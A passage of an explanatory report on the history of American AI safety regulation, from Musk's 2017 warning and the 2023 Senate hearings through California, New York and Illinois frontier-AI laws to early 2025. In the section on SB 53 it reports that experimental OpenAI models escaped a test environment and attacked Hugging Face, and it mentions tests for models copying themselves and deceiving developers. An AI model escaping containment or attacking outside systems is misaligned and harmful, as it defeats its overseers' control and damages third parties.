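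Musk made a fuller case to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. He argued that governments usually regulate an industry after years of accidents and public anger, and that this would be too late with AI. He also argued that shareholders will not let any company slow down alone, so regulators have to make every team slow down together (his full words are in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*). His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which he thought even libertarians would not want to abolish.

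Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent his time in office cutting regulations. He told Musk he was surprised by the idea of regulating "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He was also unsure what policymakers could do beyond pushing for a slowdown, as Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. Musk replied that an agency should first gain "insight" into the research and write rules afterwards. This is a reasonable answer, because an agency that only observes does not need to understand the danger in advance. John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, told KPBS that he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend. But Musk had given the governors no specific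 proposal to turn into law, and eight years passed before California enacted its law on frontier AI.

People doubted Musk's motives even then. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* repeated a charge from *Vanity Fair* that he was polishing his brand. AP reported that before he asked for AI regulation that day, he asked some governors to lift the laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, disputed the danger itself, telling an interviewer that the desire to dominate comes with testosterone, not intelligence, so machines would not have it.

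### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly.

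Musk signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg, who headed the leading developers, did not. Among smaller developers, Emad Mostaque signed; his company, Stability AI, made image generators.

Musk's signature is hard to interpret. Earlier that month he had registered the company that became xAI, and a six-month pause at OpenAI would have helped a newcomer catch up. But he had been asking for much the same thing since 2017, when he had no such company. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

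### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Two months later a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of a series of hearings on rules for AI. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and a voice-cloning program, trained on his Senate speeches, had read in his voice. The witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

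Altman asked in his opening statement for licensing and testing of models above some threshold of capability. He gave his full plan to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who wanted to hear in plain English two or three rules that each witness would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman named three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
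2. The government would set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release. One example was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met those standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend other people. The offer was a courtesy, but it also suggests that an agency for frontier AI would depend on the industry even to find its staff.

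Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked who would need a licence. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest, though legislators would have to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He repeatedly asked the senators to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source projects, and said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. That counts against the suspicion that he wanted to shut out small rivals. However, he also saw a benefit in having only a few companies at the frontier, since the government would have fewer to watch.

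Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, called the hearing historic. He could not recall large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He thought Congress had been wrong to shield online platforms, through Section 230, from lawsuits over what their users posted. But he was not sure Congress could respond to AI quickly or with enough expertise.

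His colleagues had more specific doubts. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the idea of a licence, comparing it to the one needed to build a nuclear power plant, and was baffled when IBM's Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted "precision regulation", with existing regulators enforcing rules for particular uses of AI rather than regulating the technology itself. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast, and pointed out that Congress could require labels on generated images without one. Altman agreed. He said he wanted licences for what models might become on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, not for what they could do in 2023.

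Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who led the hearings with Blumenthal, thought a new agency would fail as existing ones had, because they "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue its maker in federal court. Altman neither endorsed nor opposed the proposal. He asked, "Can't people sue us?", and added that clearer laws would be a good thing. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade, and Hawley replied that the threat of one works sooner. The proposal would have been a good test of the companies' sincerity, since liability costs large developers money and gives them no licence to shield them.

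Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, supported an agency but worried about its resources. He told the witnesses that even if Congress created ten agencies, "you guys will run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He had also heard many industries say they favoured rules and then object to every rule proposed, although he believed these witnesses were genuine. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, describing a burdensome system that only looked like action and kept out small companies.

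The senators spent little time on extinction. Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that he "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, and said he was sure it was not unemployment. When pressed, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that things could go "quite wrong". He had asked for a licensing agency but only partly stated the main justification for it, the risk of extinction. Kennedy was blunter than any of the witnesses and asked them to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone.

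Hawley also asked about the pause letter. Marcus, who had signed it along with about 27,000 others, said he took it "spiritually, not literally" and would rather delay mass release than research. Altman thought a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach because nobody had said what should happen after the six months, and he wanted audits and safety standards instead. But he also testified that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, which was close to what the letter asked of his company. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said "nobody's pausing," and Blumenthal feared that foreign adversaries would not wait.

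### Superintelligence, extinction and biological weapons

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a more ambitious request in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which concerns systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They suggested that the leading developers might merge their work into a project set up by major governments, or agree to limit the yearly growth in capability. The second option is an early version of the pacing that Amodei and others asked for in 2026.

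They also wanted an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect any AI effort above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict releases. It would focus on existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. They wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", because OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies.

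Kevin Drum objected on his blog Jabberwocking that OpenAI was asking for regulation only of systems that lay nearly twenty years away, which he called "pie in the sky". His timetable now looks too long, but the proposed rules would have placed no immediate burden on OpenAI. In the same week, Altman was complaining about the European Union's draft AI Act, which would have covered products already on sale.

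In a one-sentence statement on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities. The organisers confirmed each name by email or in person, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

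Meta's executives did not sign, according to the launch post *Statement on AI Extinction*, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or its partner Hugging Face. The center kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign it. The resulting statement was strong evidence that the people building AI took the risk of extinction seriously, but it gave legislators almost no guidance because it does not mention government.

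Amodei was much more specific when he testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July, alongside Bengio and Russell. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) sorted the risks by when they would arrive. Bias, privacy and misinformation were immediate problems. Misuse of AI for large-scale destruction, above all through biology, might be two or three years away. Loss of control, including existential risk, came last. He thought it so abstract that legislators might do best to approach it indirectly, by practising on the nearer dangers. This helps to explain why companies whose leaders talk about extinction so often support laws about weapons.

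Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that nobody can look up in a textbook or on Google. The models of the time could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that within two to three years there would be a substantial risk of their supplying all of them, unless developers added safeguards. His reasoning rested on three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was rising two to five times a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year. He multiplied these together as a rough measure of a model's power:

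Slowest case: 2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year

Fastest case: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

On these figures, models would be about 32 times as powerful after two years in the slowest case and 8,000 times as powerful after three years in the fastest. More computing power does not translate directly into skill at biology, but even the slowest case supports his advice to write rules for the technology as it would be in two or three years. In May 2025, within that period, Anthropic put its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices serious help with such weapons.

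Amodei wanted the government to tighten control of chips, chipmaking equipment and the security of trained models, and to require every new model to pass safety tests, with checks during training as well as before release. He also wanted it to fund the science of testing AI, which he called far less developed than the science of testing cars and aircraft. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, oversee the tests. He acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

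Bengio called for licences too. Russell wanted a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and he told a senator that the industry was not mature enough to regulate itself. Hawley was more interested in who owned the industry. He got Amodei to confirm that Google had bought roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and argued that control of AI by a handful of companies was itself the nightmare (transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* hearing, 2024).

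### What the government did

Four days before Amodei testified, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models internally and with outside experts, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and help outsiders report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, research harms to society and apply AI to problems such as disease. Several of these promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. Eight more companies joined in September. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Amodei asked Congress to make the testing compulsory and add standards that models would have to meet.

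Blumenthal and Hawley came closest to what Altman had requested. On 8 September 2023 they published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before release and report incidents. The outline also included Hawley's proposed right to sue. A few days later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the subcommittee that he supported the outline, but it never came to a vote. Even the pair's much narrower bill, which would have made clear that Section 230 does not protect AI companies, failed in December when Ted Cruz objected to Hawley's request that the Senate pass it by unanimous consent.

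Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, organised nine private forums between September and December 2023. Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Gates and Jensen Huang came to the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. A question about a particular rule would have been more informative. Hawley refused to attend and objected to senators taking private advice from the largest companies.

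In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published their conclusions in a "roadmap" that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. They left almost all the rules to Senate committees. The companies had asked for both regulation and research funding, and senators found it easier to agree on the funding.

Without waiting for Congress, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that imposed the period's only binding federal duties aimed at frontier models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

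Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them as well. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, at which a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the model threshold, so Biden was following Amodei's advice to legislate for the next generation of models.

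The order gave officials information but no power to block a release. It also directed NIST to write guidelines for testing, and the administration soon set up the US AI Safety Institute there. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine major new models before release, though no law required them to. The reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months, until Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

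The table compares these responses with the main requests that Altman and Amodei made to the Senate.

| Request | White House commitments | Blumenthal-Hawley outline | Biden's order | Senate roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency that licenses powerful models | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tests before release | Promised, with no pass mark | Required for a licence | Results reported, with no pass mark | Left to committees |
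| Independent audits | Outside testing promised | Audits by the licensing body | Not required | Left to committees |
| Public support for the science of testing | No | Not a main element | New guidelines from NIST | More funding recommended |
| Legal force | None | None unless enacted | Binding until repealed | None |

Congress had passed no statute regulating frontier models by the end of 2024. Only one response had legal force, and it included neither licences nor the licensing agency proposed in one other response.

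### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many researchers who study the harm that AI already does thought the warnings were a diversion. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied to the pause letter. They argued that its signatories were worrying about imaginary future minds and ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also wanted regulation, but of what companies were already doing. The journal *Nature* made a similar argument in a June editorial, and added that fear of doomsday lets technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

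One claim is that companies use distant dangers to keep regulators away from their current products. OpenAI's May proposal supports this, since the company asked for strict international control of future systems and no licences or audits for existing ones. Amodei's testimony fits the claim much less well. He asked for tests on every new model, and suggested that they could cover bias, privacy, child safety and copyright as well as weapons.

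The May hearing did not bear out the other claim, that attention is limited and time spent on extinction is lost to everything else. The senators asked mostly about elections, jobs, privacy, copyright and children. Hawley's list of the harms of AI did not include extinction, and Altman observed near the end that they had spent most of the time on current risks. Biden's order dealt with discrimination and workers' rights as well as the reporting threshold. Vice President Kamala Harris linked existential risk to current harms in London that November, when she asked whether a faulty algorithm that cost an elderly man his health insurance was not existential for him.

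Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the second claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all and registered their design before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

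Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence that one fear does not crowd out another, at least in the short time between reading a headline and answering a survey. But the experiment cannot measure how a Senate committee divides its limited hearings and staff between the two kinds of risk.

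## State safety bills in California, New York and Illinois, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the first serious American attempt to legislate in response to the warnings of 2023. The bill was less strict than what Sam Altman had proposed to the US Senate nine months earlier, since no company would need a licence. But it set specific requirements with penalties, so developers that had praised regulation in general now had to say which clauses they could accept.

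### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The three models that Epoch AI later placed above 10^26 operations all came out in 2025, so the bill probably covered no model on sale when legislators voted.

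The duties followed the life of a model:

1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model from theft and be able to shut down promptly both the training and every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety protocol setting out its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. The public would see a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could read all of it.
2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with little supervision.
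3. The developer could not release or use the model if the risk of such harm was "unreasonable".
4. From 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and send the attorney general an annual statement signed by a senior executive. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The developer judged the risk of a release itself, without needing an official's approval, and the attorney general could sue if it judged badly. Where a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. The maximum was therefore $10 million and then $30 million for the cheapest model covered, and $100 million and then $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. A court could also award damages and order the company to change its conduct.

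The bill also required judges to consider whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparable models. A company whose precautions fell behind its rivals' would have had a weaker defence, so each would have had a reason to keep up with the most careful of them.

### The developers' letters

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the country needed federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision, and that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. The case for federal rules is reasonable, but the federal bills OpenAI had endorsed that summer concerned research, education and the US AI Safety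 Institute, and none would have put comparable duties on developers. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both resigned from OpenAI, pointed out in a public letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it.

Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company thought the science of testing was too young for officials to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, and preferred to make developers liable when poor precautions led to a catastrophe. It also objected to a proposed new agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted much of this. He dropped the agency, though a nine-member board remained, and confined the main penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Anthropic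 never formally endorsed the bill, but on 21 August Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that he was not certain.

The amendments made the bill easier to comply with but less effective at preventing the worst disasters. A fine imposed after a disaster deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and the disasters Amodei had described to the Senate could cost far more.

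Google and Meta opposed the bill. Google said parts of it were not technically feasible. Meta argued that it would discourage companies from publishing open-weight models by making them responsible for what other people did with the copies. The bill partly addressed Meta's objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but the duty of reasonable care also covered many copies it did not control.

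Elon Musk posted on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Supporting it went somewhat against his interests, since xAI was about to train models large enough for the bill to cover. But he was also suing OpenAI at the time and had little reason to protect it from regulation. In September more than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers urged Newsom to sign, including some whose employers wanted him to veto it.

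### The case for the bill, the case against it and the veto

Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what large AI companies had already promised to do, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If he was right, the safety work would have cost those companies little extra, and they most likely resisted the bill because of legal exposure. A company can interpret and revise its own promises, but under SB 1047 a court would have decided which risks were "unreasonable" in a field with no settled tests.

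Opponents thought this uncertainty alone would cause harm. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's place as the industry's centre. Among researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, feared it would harm open-source and academic work. No university could afford to train a model covered by the bill, but many academics rely on open-weight models from companies that might have stopped publishing them.

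The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that thresholds based on a model's size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. But he accepted that there was a problem and that California had a role in solving it, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

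Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom's later conduct supports the complaint. The law he signed a year later has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, exempts more companies from its main duties and applies regardless of where a model is used. It retains two of the faults he had named and omits most of the vetoed bill's duties.

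### SB 53 and the move to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. It examined industries such as tobacco, where companies had known about dangers that the public did not, and recommended that the state begin by getting more information from developers. It favoured published safety practices, incident reports, whistleblower protections and outside assessment, and warned against relying on compute thresholds alone.

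Wiener then added disclosure requirements to a second bill, SB 53, which already included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing centre. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53's central requirement is that developers with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue write, publish and follow their own framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company identifies these risks, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights and who inside the company is responsible. Developers with less revenue are exempt from this requirement but must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, sets out these duties, and the table lists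 them alongside those in the vetoed bill.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release or use if the risk is unreasonable | The company follows its own framework |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None; the framework describes any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
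| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Large cloud customers | Data-centre operators check who they are | No such duty |

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the framework duty, and negligible for the largest. SB 53 also protects a narrower group of whistleblowers, so an engineer outside the safety teams who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general employment law.

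Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. This would have excused OpenAI from many of the bill's requirements. After the bill became law, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal rules. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a step in the right direction, and Google did not endorse it.

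### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was also the main prohibition in SB 1047. Developers would have faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

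Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with the exact wording of California's weaker law, and legislators then negotiated some measures back in, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the original text on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it in the new year. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

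The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. They also adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. They also gained an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers will have to register and disclose their owners. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides it first, as the White House has urged.

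Industry lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Uniformity saves companies money, but it also favours whichever law comes first. California's disclosure law came first, so a bill that companies had accepted there became an argument against a stricter one in New York. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, and by then they knew about the agreed changes. Bores called the signing a major victory, and industry-funded political groups later spent money trying to defeat him.

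### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state House had passed it unanimously and only five senators had voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill while it was in the legislature, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

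The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly resembles California's law, with New York's reporting deadline and penalties. It adds an annual independent audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

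TechNet, a trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The auditors check whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework. This is a narrower and easier task than certifying that a model is safe, for which TechNet's objection would be a serious problem. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, sees a weakness in this narrower check, because a company can follow its plan exactly and still release something dangerous.

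Large developers must register with Illinois from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, so no state requires an outside audit yet. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own if the federal standard is equivalent and includes audits. OpenAI told a committee in April that it still thought the federal government was well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set "a de facto national direction of travel". This was a considerable change from two years earlier, when it complained about a patchwork of state laws. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the US market for AI.

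### The accusation that OpenAI broke SB 53

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The next month, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company had once opposed the law. About three weeks after OpenAI's request, a watchdog accused it of breaking the version already in force.

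The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law. In the framework it published in May to satisfy the law, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning it one of three risk tiers in each. But OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Midas counted at least three violations in the year. The maximum penalty for three is $3 million.

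OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published assessments of these models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattack. The company said the newer document explains how its practices match what regulators require.

This answer is fair on cyberattack, where OpenAI did publish an assessment under another name. It is much weaker on loss of control, which Midas says the older policy does not cover. If OpenAI assessed that risk under its new framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary. If it did not assess the risk, it seems to have departed from the framework. A court would also need to establish that each model exceeded 10^26 operations, since the duty applies only above that threshold.

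The dispute shows that SB 53 gives developers an awkward incentive to write vague frameworks. Midas could accuse OpenAI only because the company's framework set out specific categories and tiers that an outsider could look for. A vaguer framework would have been legally safer for OpenAI but worse for everyone else.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, issued a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The suit centres on the Hugging Face attack, not on the missing tiers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (p. 1). It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its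 safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). By early December no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke SB 53.

The older laws may suit the case better. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the case, because its definition of an incident included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A court can also use the older laws to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits,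 whereas the main sanction in SB 53 is a fine.

### Whether companies backed only the mildest duties

| Bill | Strongest duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta | Musk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | No release or use of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Opposed | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | In favour | Vetoed in September 2024 |
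| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Sought other routes to compliance; asked in 2026 for a stronger law | Endorsed | Meta mildly favourable; Google did not endorse | Did not endorse | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Originally a ban like SB 1047's; now a framework and 72-hour reports | Welcomed at signing | Welcomed at signing | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | In force from January 2027 |
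| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audit | Supported | Supported | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Signed in July 2026; audits from 2028 |

Until the end of 2025 the suspicion looks largely correct. OpenAI opposed the bill that could have made it pay heavily and was comfortable with laws that mostly required it to publish information. Anthropic also became more supportive, though it had been more favourable to begin with. Illinois is an exception because both companies supported a requirement that neither California nor New York imposes, an audit of paperwork and internal controls. That requirement is modest, since the audit cannot stop a release.

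Anthropic defends its approach with Amodei's argument for starting with disclosure and waiting for evidence before asking for binding tests. The company also argued in 2025 that testing methods change within months, so a standard written into law would soon be obsolete. When it endorsed SB 53, it said that a legal duty to disclose would stop developers from quietly cutting back their safety programmes as competition grew. Its support for the Illinois audits and its own proposals of June 2026 are consistent with this defence.

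The argument works well against a state that dictates particular tests, but SB 1047 let each developer write its own protocol and held the developer responsible if inadequate care led to disaster. Anthropic had proposed roughly this approach in July 2024. It still endorsed SB 53, which contains no such liability. A preference for learning before legislating explains why the company did not want compulsory tests in 2025, but not why it stopped asking for liability.

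## Washington's turn against safety rules, January 2025 to March 2026

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, ending the reporting duties it had placed on frontier developers. His campaign had complained in its platform that the order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. On 23 January he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for it.

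### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign leaders at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, which had been the theme of the first such summit in 2023. He promised that the administration would resist excessive regulation at home and would not accept foreign governments tightening the rules on American companies. Near the end of his speech, he added that not all safety concerns would be dropped (*Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's joint pledge (Adamson and Madhani, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, 2025).

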